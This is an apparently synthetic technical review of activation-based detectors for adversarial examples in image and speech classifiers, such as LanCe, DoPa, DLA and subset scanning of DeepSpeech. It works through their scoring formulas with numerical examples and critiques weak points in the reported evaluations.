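Neither paper gives a false-positive rate or the number of test images, so these small differences don't establish which detector is better. The false-positive rate is especially important here because *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says that Hayes's method often mistakes the important parts of real objects for patches.

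In *LanCe*, Xu and colleagues repaired images by filling in each detected patch from the surrounding pixels, which raised the networks' accuracy by 80 to 82 percentage points. This result is more informative about activations, because accuracy could hardly have risen that much unless the most active region was usually the patch.

However, the detector uses activations only to choose where to crop the image. It then detects patches by the texture of the pixels, so its detection rates don't directly test whether patches cause abnormal activations. A patch with the texture of a natural object might dominate the network's activations and still go undetected.

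### Why patches need large activations

Yu and colleagues tested the activations directly and found a cause unrelated to meaning. Many image CNNs average the last convolutional layer's activations over all positions before choosing a class. A patch strongly affects only the few positions near it, so its effect there has to be large enough to shift the average. If a layer has 49 positions and 45 of them each favour the correct class by 1 point, the four that the patch controls must favour the wrong class by more than 11 points on average.

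Yu and colleagues measured how much a patch covering 5% of the image changed the activations at its centre in a ResNet-50 network, relative to the average size of the activations for clean images. The ratio rose from 1.05 in an early block to 3.39 in the last. They predicted from theory that the largest change in the last layer would be at least 2.2 times the clean average, which held for 99.2% of test images. These changes are large, but far smaller than the 31-fold gap between the two sets of synthetic patterns in *DoPa*. The two ratios measure different things, but the comparison suggests that a working attack needs far less abnormal activations than activation maximisation produces.

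Other patch defences rely on the same effect. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks in which each unit takes input from only a small part of the image. This forces the attacker to create a small region of abnormally high values, which the defence can mask. *SpaNN* (2025) detects multiple patches by applying a series of thresholds to the first convolutional layer's activations.

Yu and colleagues say the effect occurs only when the perturbation is localised, but the four attacks that Xu and colleagues used against their command classifier spread small changes through the clip. That type of classifier also doesn't average over positions. Its output layer adds up so many activations that tiny shifts in all of them can change the label without any single activation being unusual. Tiny changes to the input add up in the same way in FGSM.

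### What faint perturbations do

Image studies disagree about whether faint perturbations raise activations. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) attacked two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative method similar to BIM. In the layer before the output, the adversarial images generally produced higher average activations than clean ones. The adversarial images also activated many channels (the outputs of individual filters) that clean images of the same class rarely activate, and suppressed some that clean images often activate.

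Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, found almost the opposite in a larger network trained on ImageNet. They compared 4,000 adversarial images with 50,000 clean ones. Clean images averaged about one class with a logit above 20, while only about one in a hundred adversarial images had any. The network still gave the wrong class a high probability because the logits of all the other classes had fallen even further.

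Li and Li did find an abnormality in combinations of activations. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much activations vary along them across images. Adversarial images were less extreme than clean ones along the directions with the most variation, but some were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean along those with the least. A classifier based on these directions separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy. But the directions contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so Li and Li concluded that an attacker who knew of the defence could remove the abnormality without spoiling the attack.

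Differences between the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. PGD uses the full perturbation allowed to increase the error, whereas Li and Li's attack penalises larger perturbations. The networks, datasets and layers also differed. Whatever the cause, a check for large activations would be less reliable than a check for an unusual pattern across many units. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) supports this view. In an undefended network, clean images strongly activated the channels that support the prediction, while adversarial images tended to amplify channels that count against it.

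Attacks also differ in how much abnormality they cause. *DLA* (2019), which detects attacks from the activations of a network's dense layers, found that images altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack overlapped with clean images more than those from the other attacks it tested did. This would be expected, because the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, looked at how a perturbation grows inside the network. They ran each clean image and an altered copy through the same network, and measured how much the difference between them grew from one layer to the next:

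A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k,

where d_k is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations at layer k. They first set a normal limit for each step using harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacks exceeded the limit somewhere, compared with 3.6% of harmless changes. On average, the largest single jump accounted for 70% of the total growth.

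This is good evidence that faint attacks behave differently from ordinary noise inside a network. But some Carlini-Wagner examples stayed within the limits at every layer, and Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting. Measuring it also requires the clean original, which a deployed detector doesn't have, so their detector has to estimate from clean training data how a single input's activations normally relate across layers.

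### Traces of the original class

Another reason to expect abnormal activations applies even if none of them are large. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, reasoned that a small perturbation may push an image into the wrong class while leaving much of its original pattern in place. Its activations should then be "too atypical" of the predicted class and "too typical" of the class it came from. *When Not to Classify* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, adds that this is plausible because the attacker has to keep people from noticing the attack.

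Their detector models the activations that each class normally produces in a chosen layer. For a new image, it takes the predicted class and whichever other class fits the activations best, then calculates the relative probability of the two in two ways: P from the activation models and Q from the network's output. The suspicion score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far P departs from Q:

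D(P‖Q) = Σ_c P_c log(P_c / Q_c).

Suppose the network gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 5%. If the activation models give 90% and 10%, the score is 0.02. If they give 20% and 80%, the score is 1.9, because the activations still look like those for "dog".

Using both classes matters because a detector that checks only whether the activations are unlikely for the predicted class can miss attacks. Miller and colleagues cite tests of an earlier detector of this kind against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, it rated the altered image as more normal than the original.

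*The Odds are Odd* (2019) found traces of the original class by adding random noise to adversarial images. The noise tended to move their features back towards the original class, though usually not far enough to restore the correct label. On average, the adversarial images were farther from the nearest class boundary than clean images were (0.37 compared with 0.27), so this movement wasn't due to their having only just crossed a boundary.

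*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) instead proposes that adversarial images produce combinations of features not found in clean images of any class. The differences appeared from the early layers onwards. Retraining only those layers on adversarial examples made the network much less vulnerable, while retraining only the late layers did not make it robust. If this account is right, looking for the original class in the activations may not help much, but comparing them with the predicted class could still reveal a mismatch.

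The command classifier allows such a mismatch because thousands of activations feed into only twelve logits. When an attack turns "yes" into "no", most of the activation pattern could stay close to that of "yes" and differ from the standard pattern for "no", even if no activation is especially large. A clean "yes" that the classifier mistakes for "no" could show the same mismatch and cause a false alarm.

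## How does the activation check carry over from images to an audio CNN?

Xu and colleagues' audio detector, like their image detector, compares each input with a stored reference for the class the network predicted. But it compares the activations themselves instead of textures, so its results are better evidence of whether attacks cause abnormal activations.

The audio method first appeared in *DoPa* in August 2019. *LanCe*, which appeared in October, uses the same detector. Xu and colleagues presented *LanCe* at a design-automation conference in Beijing in January 2020.

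### Why the detector doesn't examine the input

Xu and colleagues dropped the texture test because they saw no recognisable pattern to inspect after the MFCC step. An MFCC grid is hard for a person to read because the final cosine transform mixes all the frequency bands into every coefficient, so neighbouring coefficients don't correspond to neighbouring pitches.

But the grid still contains the information that distinguishes one word from another, or the CNN couldn't classify it. Spectral features can also contain signs of an attack. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), one group trained a CNN on such features to recognise clips made with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, and its accuracy was close to 100%. But such a classifier learns from examples of the attack. *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification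 for Deep Speech Recognition* (2019) concluded that trained detectors can recognise known attacks accurately but that unknown attacks need more work. A reference made from clean speech doesn't require examples of the attack.

Cropping to the most active region wouldn't have helped with audio either, because none of the four attacks on the command classifier is confined to one region.

### From a clip to an inconsistency score

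The defender first runs clean recordings of each word through the CNN and averages the activations in the last convolutional layer. The result is the word's standard activation pattern. When a new clip arrives, the classifier processes it as usual and predicts a word. The detector takes the clip's activations from the same layer and compares them with the standard pattern of the predicted word:

D = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

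Here aᵢ is the clip's activation at unit i, sᵢ is the standard pattern's activation at that unit, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The fraction is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two patterns rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when they are exact opposites. The inconsistency score D therefore ranges from 0 to 2.

Suppose the layer has only six units and the standard pattern for "no" is (8, 6, 1, 1, 2, 0). A clean "no" produces (7, 6, 1, 2, 2, 0). Both patterns average 3, so the deviations from the average are (5, 3, −2, −2, −1, −3) for the standard pattern and (4, 3, −2, −1, −1, −3) for the clip. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results gives 45. The squared deviations add up to 52 and 40, and the square root of 52 × 40 is 45.6. The correlation is therefore 45 / 45.6, or 0.987, and D is about 0.013.

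Now suppose an attacker alters a "yes" so that the classifier outputs "no", and the activations are (7, 3, 4, 1, 3, 0). The average is again 3, but the sum of products falls to 31 and the squared deviations add up to 30. The correlation is 0.785 and D is about 0.215.

Xu and colleagues flag a clip when D exceeds 0.11, so their detector would accept the first clip and flag the second. In their experiments, clean clips usually scored below 0.1 and adversarial clips above 0.18, so they concluded that a wide range of thresholds would work. However, the detector missed 5% to 8% of adversarial clips, depending on the attack. Those clips must have scored 0.11 or less, close to or among the scores of clean speech, so the threshold matters more than the typical scores suggest.

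### A test of shape rather than size

D is based on a correlation, which ignores the overall scale of a pattern. Doubling every activation in the clean example gives (14, 12, 2, 4, 4, 0), and D is still 0.013. Yet the detector's hypothesis is about unusually large activations. In the worked example, all three patterns add up to 18, and the adversarial clip has no activation above 7, while the standard pattern has one of 8. The detector flags the adversarial clip because its activity is in the wrong units.

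The score does rise when a few activations grow much more than the rest. If the third activation in the clean clip jumped from 1 to 31, D would rise to 1.08. But the detector can't register an increase that scales all activations by the same factor, and there is some evidence that overall size helps reveal attacks. Bai and colleagues found higher average activations in attacked image networks, and *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) reports higher-than-expected activations at some units of attacked audio models. A detector could record the overall size of a pattern as well as its shape with almost no extra computation. Comparing the two signals would show which one reveals attacks.

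Miller and colleagues' explanation is that an attacked input keeps much of its original activation pattern. Good results from a correlation test fit this explanation better than the one that motivated the audio detector. Unlike their detector, the audio detector doesn't check whether the input resembles another class, although it already stores a standard pattern for every word.

Storing one average per label could also work poorly for the "any other word" label, which the usual test on Warden's dataset includes. Suppose that label covers two words that produce the patterns (8, 2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 8). Their average is (4, 2, 2, 4), which resembles neither. A clip that produces exactly the first pattern would have a correlation of only 0.33 with the average, so D would be 0.67 and the detector would flag ordinary speech. Storing several patterns for that label would solve the problem, but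 Xu and colleagues don't discuss it.

The method also assumes that the network outputs whole words. Xu and colleagues describe speech recognition as a longer process in which a CNN proposes phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and a dictionary and language model turn them into words, but they tested the detector only on a command classifier. Protecting the longer process would require a standard pattern for each phoneme and a way to find where each one begins and ends.

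### Reported detection rates

The detector flagged 95% of FGSM clips, 94% of BIM clips, 94% of Carlini-Wagner clips and 92% of genetic-attack clips. The mean of these rates is 93.75%, but the abstract of *DoPa* gives the lowest, 92%, as the detection rate.

Xu and colleagues compared these results with those of two rival detectors, which they re-implemented. Temporal dependency, which compares a transcript of part of a recording with a transcript of the whole, detected 88–91% of attacks. A method that compares the outputs of several speech recognisers detected 68–81%.

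The comparison with temporal dependency may not be fair. As *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes it, the method uses the word error rate to measure how much the two transcripts differ. That works for sentences, but a one-second clip contains a single word, so the two transcripts usually match completely or not at all. A partial clip may also cut the word in half. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the method.

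The number of test clips is also missing. If there were 100 clips per attack, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between two detectors, but would be unlikely to produce the larger gap between the activation check and the method that uses several recognisers.

There is no published false-positive rate for any of the three detectors either. Xu and colleagues found the threshold of 0.11 by grid search, trying a series of values and keeping the best. If they had looked only for the highest detection rate, they would have ended up with the lowest threshold they tried, because it flags the most clips. So they probably measured false alarms in some form but didn't publish the result.

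The 2022 survey describes a detector by Rajaratnam and colleagues that had a recall (detection rate) of 91.2% against the genetic attack and a precision of 93.5%, meaning that 93.5% of the clips it flagged were adversarial. If their test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial clips, the false-positive rate was about 6%. The activation check's 92% detection rate against the same attack could be a better or worse result, depending on how many clean clips it flagged.

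Xu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of clips for choosing the threshold. If they reused the test clips, the effect on the detection rates was probably small, since they were tuning only one number. A more serious limitation is that they seem to have chosen the threshold using the same attacks they reported results on. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how well the detector would handle a fifth attack, even though the standard patterns come from clean speech alone.

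### The model and the attacks

Xu and colleagues don't make it entirely clear which model and data produced these numbers. For both the command classifier and the dataset, they cite a 2001 US patent on recognising spoken commands for an interactive computer display. The patent is much older than the "Google Voice Command dataset" they name, so the citation must be a mistake. They probably used Warden's dataset and the CNN that Google published with TensorFlow. The model affects how to interpret the results because it determines how many activations the last convolutional layer has and how often the classifier misclassifies clean speech.

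Xu and colleagues call the four attacks physical, but they don't describe a loudspeaker, microphone or room. They cite Yakura and Sakuma's attack, which worked when played aloud, as an example of a physical audio attack, but they didn't test it. The results therefore apply to files fed directly to the classifier, and playback could improve or worsen them.

*DoPa* also doesn't specify how loud the perturbations were or whether the three gradient-based attacks altered the waveform or the MFCC grid. A perturbation applied directly to the grid might not correspond to any sound a loudspeaker could play. If the perturbations were louder than the attacks needed, they would probably have disturbed the activations more, raising the detection rates above what they would be against an attacker who kept the perturbations as quiet as possible.

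### Repairing a flagged clip

Refusing every suspicious command would be a nuisance, so Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the original word. Their method assumes the attack works by raising the activations that normally support the wrong word. The defender finds the six largest activations in the predicted word's standard pattern and suppresses the same six in the clip being checked. The output layer then recalculates the scores from the remaining activations.

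In the six-unit example, suppose that the logit for "no" is the sum of the first two activations and the logit for "yes" is twice the third. The adversarial clip, with activations (7, 3, 4, 1, 3, 0), has a logit of 10 for "no" and 8 for "yes". The first two activations are the largest in the standard pattern for "no". Setting those two activations to zero in the clip reduces the logit for "no" to 0 and leaves the logit for "yes" at 8, so the classifier returns the original word, "yes".

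Xu and colleagues compared this method with temporal dependency and with noise flooding, which adds random noise to the clip to disrupt the perturbation. The table gives the share of attacked clips that the classifier labelled correctly after each kind of repair.

| Repair | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Genetic | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 4% | 13% | – |
| Noise flooding | 62% | 65% | 62% | 59% | 1,246 ms |
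| Temporal dependency | 85% | 83% | 80% | 80% | 1,813 ms |
| Suppressing six activations | 87% | 88% | 85% | 83% | 521 ms |

On average, suppressing six activations raised accuracy from 8% to about 86%. This is close to the 87.8% that Tang and Lin measured for Google's classifier on clean speech, and the BIM result is slightly above that figure. Xu and colleagues may have used a more accurate version of the classifier, or they may have attacked only clips that it originally labelled correctly. Without the accuracy on clean clips, it is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy was recovered.

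The repair appears to have worked on most of the clips that the detector caught. Out of 100 clips, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the classifier on 96, and the detector would have flagged about 90 of those. Accuracy rose by 81 points, so if the defence changed only the flagged clips, roughly nine in ten of them ended up with the right word.

That effect is surprisingly large, because removing six of the nearly 28,000 activations that feed the TensorFlow classifier's output layer would rarely change the result. It makes more sense if "activation" here means the combined output of a whole filter, since the layer has 64 filters and suppressing six removes almost a tenth of them. Xu and colleagues use the word this way in the image half of their method, where they add up the "activations" of all the filters at each position.

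This reading would also help explain the low scores of clean clips. One speaker may say "yes" a tenth of a second later than another, which moves the activations along the time axis. That delay would make a large difference in a comparison of 28,000 individual positions but would hardly change each filter's average. Anyone reproducing the detector has to choose between the two versions, which could perform very differently.

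Returning the word with the second-highest score whenever the detector flags a clip would be simpler and might work as well. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to push the wrong word ahead by little more than necessary, so the original word may often be in second place. Suppressing the main activations for the predicted word would then tend to restore the original even if the attack hadn't raised those activations abnormally. Xu and colleagues didn't include this baseline, so the recovery results are weak evidence for their account of how attacks work.

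Adversarial audio could be difficult to repair when the original word sounds like the attacker's target. "No" and "go" share a vowel, so they probably activate some of the same filters. If an attacker turns "go" into "no", suppressing the activations for "no" could also remove part of the evidence for "go".

Repair also makes false alarms more harmful. The clean "no" in the example, (7, 6, 1, 2, 2, 0), scores 13 for "no" and 2 for "yes". If the detector flagged it by mistake, the repair would reduce the score for "no" to 0, and the classifier would output "yes". The device might then carry out the wrong command, whereas if it rejected the clip, it would only have to ask the user to repeat the command. The published accuracies cover only attacked clips, so they don't include these errors.

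### Computing cost

In *LanCe*, Xu and colleagues report that the method took 521 milliseconds and about 500 million operations. It was 2.4 times as fast as noise flooding and 3.5 times as fast as temporal dependency, which has to run the recogniser more than once.

The comparison with the standard pattern can account for very little of this. Correlating even all 28,000 activations takes only a few hundred thousand operations. The second convolutional layer of the TensorFlow classifier alone needs about 70 million multiplications, because each of its activations is a weighted sum of 2,560 numbers. Recalculating the output after a repair adds only about 332,000 multiplications. Memory isn't a problem either, because twelve standard patterns of 28,000 numbers each would take up about 1.3 megabytes, and patterns with one number per filter would need only a few kilobytes.

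The 521 milliseconds are harder to interpret, because Xu and colleagues don't name the hardware. Tang and colleagues needed 146 milliseconds to run Google's classifier on a Raspberry Pi. If Xu and colleagues used a similar device, the defence more than tripled the time per clip, which the small amount of extra arithmetic wouldn't explain. A slower device or inefficient code could account for the difference. The ratios between the methods are probably more reliable than the times, if they all ran on the same machine.

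### Later versions and related detectors

No other group appears to have published a replication of the audio experiment. The original researchers and a fourth author extended the work in *LanCeX* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which reports average detection rates of 91% for image classification, 85% for object detection and 90% for audio. The audio average is nearly four points lower than the mean of the four earlier results. *LanCeX* describes its targets as "condensed" attacks, whose perturbations occupy a small area, so the two averages may come from different tests.

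*DLA* (November 2019) provides separate evidence that an activation check can work on both images and audio, though its method differs in most other respects. It feeds the activations of a network's dense layers, whose units each take input from the whole previous layer, to a second neural network called the alarm model. The alarm model is trained on clean and adversarial examples to recognise attacks.

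*DLA* used DeepSpeech as its speech system. A trained alarm model suits a transcription system because it doesn't need a standard pattern for every possible output. The recordings produced activation sequences of different lengths, so the researchers replaced the alarm model they had used for images with a recurrent one that reads a sequence step by step.

Against Carlini and Wagner's audio attack, the detector had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On images, alarm models trained and tested on the same attack scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and between 0.73 and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The check thus worked about as well on speech as on the photographs, but much less well than on the digits.

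An F1 score of 0.82 is less impressive than it may seem, because a detector that flags everything scores 0.67 when half of the inputs are adversarial. On CIFAR-10, *DLA* reports an average false-positive rate of 22% and a miss rate of 16%, which give an F1 score of about 0.82 if clean and adversarial inputs are equal in number. The audio detector's mix of errors may differ, but its score is consistent with falsely flagging more than one in five clean recordings.

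*DLA* also includes two checks on images that would be useful for the command classifier. One adds noise to clean images, as strong as the attacks' perturbations, to test whether the detector is merely reacting to noise. For FGSM on MNIST, the F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.90, so noise caused some confusion but didn't explain most of the detections. The same test with noisy speech would help show whether the correlation check can tell an attack from noise caused by a bad microphone.

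In the other check, the researchers trained an alarm model to recognise clean images that the network had misclassified, but it couldn't. This is mildly encouraging for the audio detector, because it suggests that ordinary mistakes don't have to produce abnormal activations. But the result comes from images and from different layers, so misclassified commands could still cause false alarms.

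## Can a search over all activations find the abnormal ones?

Subset scanning searches a layer for units that are more active than they usually are on clean speech. It compares every clip with the same clean recordings, whatever the network outputs, so unlike the correlation check, it does not need a standard pattern for each word and can be used with a transcription system. It also tests more directly whether attacks produce unusually large activations, because the correlation check ignores the overall size of the activations.

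Statisticians developed the method to find unusual patterns in data such as disease reports. Researchers at IBM's Nairobi laboratory applied it to image networks and then, in 2020, to speech. In the speech study, Akinwande and colleagues scanned two transcription systems, DeepSpeech and Lingvo.

### How unusual is one activation?

The defender first runs M clean recordings, called the background, through the network and stores every activation in a chosen layer. When a new clip arrives, the detector ranks each unit's activation among the M background values for the same unit:

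p = (number of background activations at least as large + 1) / (M + 1).

The result is an empirical p-value. If 7 of 800 background clips activate a unit at least as strongly as the new clip does, p is 8/801, or about 0.01. The smallest possible p with 800 background clips is 1/801, or about 0.001.

Ranking puts all units on the same scale, which matters because an activation of 5 may be ordinary at one unit and extreme at another. It also avoids assuming that activations follow a bell curve. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, found that the activations in some layers were highly skewed or had two peaks. A clean clip's p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas an attack that raises activations should produce too many small ones.

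### Scoring groups of units

A single small p-value means little. One of the DeepSpeech layers in the study has 163,840 activations per clip, counting each unit once for every time step, so about 1,600 of them should have p-values below 0.01 by chance. The detector therefore scores groups of units. For a group of N units, of which a share q have p-values of at most α, the Berk-Jones statistic is

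score = N · [q ln(q/α) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − α))].

The part in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed share of small p-values and the expected share. Among 100 units, about 5 should have p-values of at most 0.05. The score is 0 if exactly 5 do and 14 if 20 do. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) explains that the statistic compares an even spread of p-values with a piecewise constant one, which here has one density below α and another above it.

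The detector searches for the group of units and the α, capped at 0.5, that give the highest score. A layer of J units has 2^J possible groups, a number with almost 50,000 digits when J is 163,840. Daniel Neill showed in 2012 that an exhaustive search is unnecessary for a large class of scores, a result called the linear-time subset scanning property. For any fixed α, the best group contains exactly the units whose p-values are at most α. The detector can therefore sort the units by p-value and test only J groups, starting with the unit that has the smallest p-value and adding the next unit each time.

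In each of these groups, α is the largest p-value, so q is 1 and the score for k units simplifies to k · ln(1/α). Suppose five units have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.45.

| Units in the group | Largest p-value (α) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 4.0 |

The detector picks the first three units, and the clip's score is 9.7. Adding the fourth unit while keeping α at 0.04 would lower the score to 7.4.

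### Clean clips have a best group too

The search always returns the highest-scoring group of units, so even a clean clip gets a positive score. For example, if ten units have evenly spaced p-values of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the detector picks the four units with the smallest p-values, and the score is 4.2. In a large layer with evenly spread p-values, the best group contains about 37% of the units, and the score is about 0.37 times J, the number of units in the layer. The largest DeepSpeech layer in the study has 327,680 activations, so ordinary speech scores about 120,000.

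This makes the scan less sensitive to small groups of abnormal activations. If an attack gave 1,000 of those 327,680 activations the smallest possible p-value and left the rest unchanged, the score would rise by only about 630, or half a percent. With 800 background clips, the search would single out the abnormal activations only if they made up at least about 6% of the layer. Otherwise it would return a broad group of mostly normal ones. Real p-values are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, but it suggests that in a large layer the scan can reliably detect only attacks that change many activations.

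Other statistics favour smaller groups. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, used one called Higher Criticism, which divides the excess of small p-values by its standard deviation:

score = |N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α)),

where N_α is the number of p-values below α. In the five-unit example, one unit scores 9.95, two score 9.90 and three score 8.49, so this statistic would pick only the first unit. Akinwande and colleagues used Berk-Jones throughout, so it isn't known which statistic works better on speech.

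### The image experiments

Cintas and colleagues scanned autoencoders, networks trained to compress and then reproduce their input. They attacked a separate image classifier and kept only the altered images that fooled it. They then ran these images through an autoencoder and scanned its layers one at a time, using 7,000 background images, 1,500 clean ones and 1,500 adversarial ones. The table gives the AUC for BIM attacks on pictures of clothing and on handwritten digits.

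| Convolutional layer | Clothing | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.382 |
| 4 | 0.403 | 0.270 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.228 |
| 6 | 0.342 | 0.259 |
| 7 | 0.594 | 0.693 |

The first layer gave similarly high AUCs for the other three attacks, between 0.859 and 1. Cintas and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers fail because the autoencoder maps an altered image back to a normal representation. That would explain an AUC of 0.5, but not one of 0.228. With 1,500 images of each kind, a value that low can't be chance. In those layers, the adversarial images had fewer unusually high activations than the clean ones.

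The attacks targeted a different network, so the good results in the first layer don't depend on the autoencoder being fooled. The scan may have just detected added noise. Running the scan on images with random noise of the same strength would help show whether it did.

Stronger perturbations were easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, the AUC for FGSM was 0.755 when each pixel could change by up to 10% of its range and 0.997 with a limit of 30%. On the simpler clothing pictures, a change of 1% was enough for an AUC of 0.974.

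Cintas and colleagues also tested whether searching for a group works better than averaging. They scanned the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the pixel-by-pixel difference between its input and output. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for a minimal change, the scan had an AUC of 0.992 on the digits, compared with 0.574 for the average error. On the clothing pictures, the figures were 0.599 and 0.477. But the scan also ranks each pixel against clean images, which the average doesn't, so the improvement may come from the ranking rather than the search. The speech study has no such comparison. An obvious baseline would be a detector that averages the p-values across a layer.

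### Results on speech

Akinwande and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method and Lingvo with the masked attack by Qin and colleagues. On DeepSpeech, the attack succeeded for 92 of 100 clips from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and 189 of 200 from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. On Lingvo, it succeeded for all 130 LibriSpeech clips. The researchers drew the adversarial clips for each test at random from these successes.

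They scanned four layers of each system, one at a time. The letters A to D below follow the order in which they list each system's layers, so layer A of Lingvo does not correspond to layer A of DeepSpeech.

| System and recordings | Background / clean / adversarial clips | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice | 800 / 200 / 90 | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.973 | 0.903 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | 800 / 200 / 90 | 0.568 | 0.038 | 0.982 | 0.527 |
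| Lingvo, LibriSpeech | 300 / 100 / 100 | 0.755 | 0.491 | 0.571 | 0.479 |

The abstract gives only the best AUC, 0.98. In layer C of DeepSpeech, the scan did slightly better than temporal dependency, which had an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. But the average of all twelve AUCs is 0.56, so a defender who picked a layer at random could expect to do little better than chance.

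Akinwande and colleagues left the choice of layer to future work. Layer C was the best on both sets of recordings, so a defender who had chosen it using the Common Voice attacks would also have done well on LibriSpeech. Layer D's Common Voice result would have been misleading, because its AUC fell from 0.903 there to 0.527 on LibriSpeech. Choosing a layer this way also requires examples of an attack, which partly removes the method's main advantage of needing only clean recordings.

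### An AUC far below chance

The AUC of 0.038 in layer B means that a random adversarial clip scored higher than a random clean one in only about 4% of pairs, so the adversarial clips generally looked less extreme than ordinary speech. A detector that flagged low scores instead of high ones would have had an AUC of 0.962. On Common Voice, reversing the test in the same layer would have raised the AUC from 0.158 to 0.842.

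In layer B, the adversarial clips differed clearly from the clean ones, but in the opposite direction to what the scan looks for. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that attacks systematically produce higher-than-expected activations at some units. That may be true of layer C, but the layer B results suggest that the same attack can also make high activations rarer.

The p-value formula can't detect a drop in activity. Suppose a unit is active in 790 of 800 clean clips but outputs zero for a new clip. That is unusual, but all 800 background activations are at least zero, so p is 1 and the unit isn't flagged. Counting the background activations no larger than the new one would give a p-value of 11/801, or 0.014, and the unit would look suspicious.

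Ties at zero are common because Akinwande and colleagues recorded activations after the network had replaced negative values with zero. In *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023) point out that the formula makes the p-values of tied activations too high. They instead calculate a range for each tie, and a detector can draw a value from it at random. This removes the bias, but the test can still detect only high activations.

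Rateike and colleagues scanned language models, where unusual inputs raised some activations and lowered others. To catch both, one of their methods runs two scans, one for unusually high activations and one for unusually low ones, and flags whatever either scan finds. For DeepSpeech, this might have made layer B one of the best layers instead of the worst. But each clean clip could then be wrongly flagged by either scan, so the threshold would have to be stricter.

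### Differences between the recordings

The AUC of 0.973 on Common Voice may partly measure how well the scan distinguishes training clips from test clips, rather than clean clips from adversarial ones. Akinwande and colleagues took the background and the clean clips from the training set but made the adversarial clips from the test set. Unaltered test clips might also have received unusual scores if the two sets differ in their speakers or microphones, or if DeepSpeech had been trained on some of the training clips.

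The LibriSpeech test has a different problem. The background was the first 800 clips of a set, the clean clips were the next 200, and the adversarial clips were altered versions of some of the first 200, so the background contained the original of every adversarial clip. A single original can change a p-value by at most 1/801, but the background may also have contained other recordings of the adversarial clips' speakers. If the files were ordered by speaker, the clean clips could have come from people missing from the background, which might have made their activations look more unusual.

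That would lower the AUC. It could therefore explain part of the 0.038 in layer B, but it would make the 0.982 in layer C harder to achieve. For Lingvo, the background and clean clips came from positions 201 to 600 in the set and the attacked clips from the first 130, so the background did not include the originals.

A better control would be to scan the unaltered originals of the adversarial clips, using a background that contains neither the originals nor the adversarial versions. If the originals scored like other clean speech, the difference between their scores and those of the adversarial versions would have to come from the attack.

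The scan also covered only part of each DeepSpeech clip. Because recordings vary in length, Akinwande and colleagues cut the activations to the length of the shortest clip, which left 80 time steps for Common Voice and 64 for LibriSpeech. At 50 steps per second, this is 1.6 and 1.3 seconds of recordings that averaged about four seconds. The researchers expected this to matter little because both attacks alter the whole waveform, and they obtained similar results with other segments. An attack that alters only one moment of a long recording could fall outside the scanned part.

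The perturbations may also have been easier to detect than they had to be. Carlini and Wagner's attack continues to make a perturbation quieter after it first succeeds, but Akinwande and colleagues ran it for only 100 iterations. A longer run might have produced quieter perturbations that disturbed fewer activations. Neither attack was designed to evade the scan.

### The weakest result is the convolutional one

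DeepSpeech has no convolutional layers, so the best results in the speech study provide little evidence about CNNs. *Deep Speech* (2014), which introduced the system, describes five hidden layers, of which only the fourth is recurrent. Mozilla's version has the same basic arrangement, with three dense layers, a recurrent layer and another dense layer before the output, according to *Deep Speech Based End-to-End Automated Speech Recognition (ASR) for Indian-English Accents* (2022).

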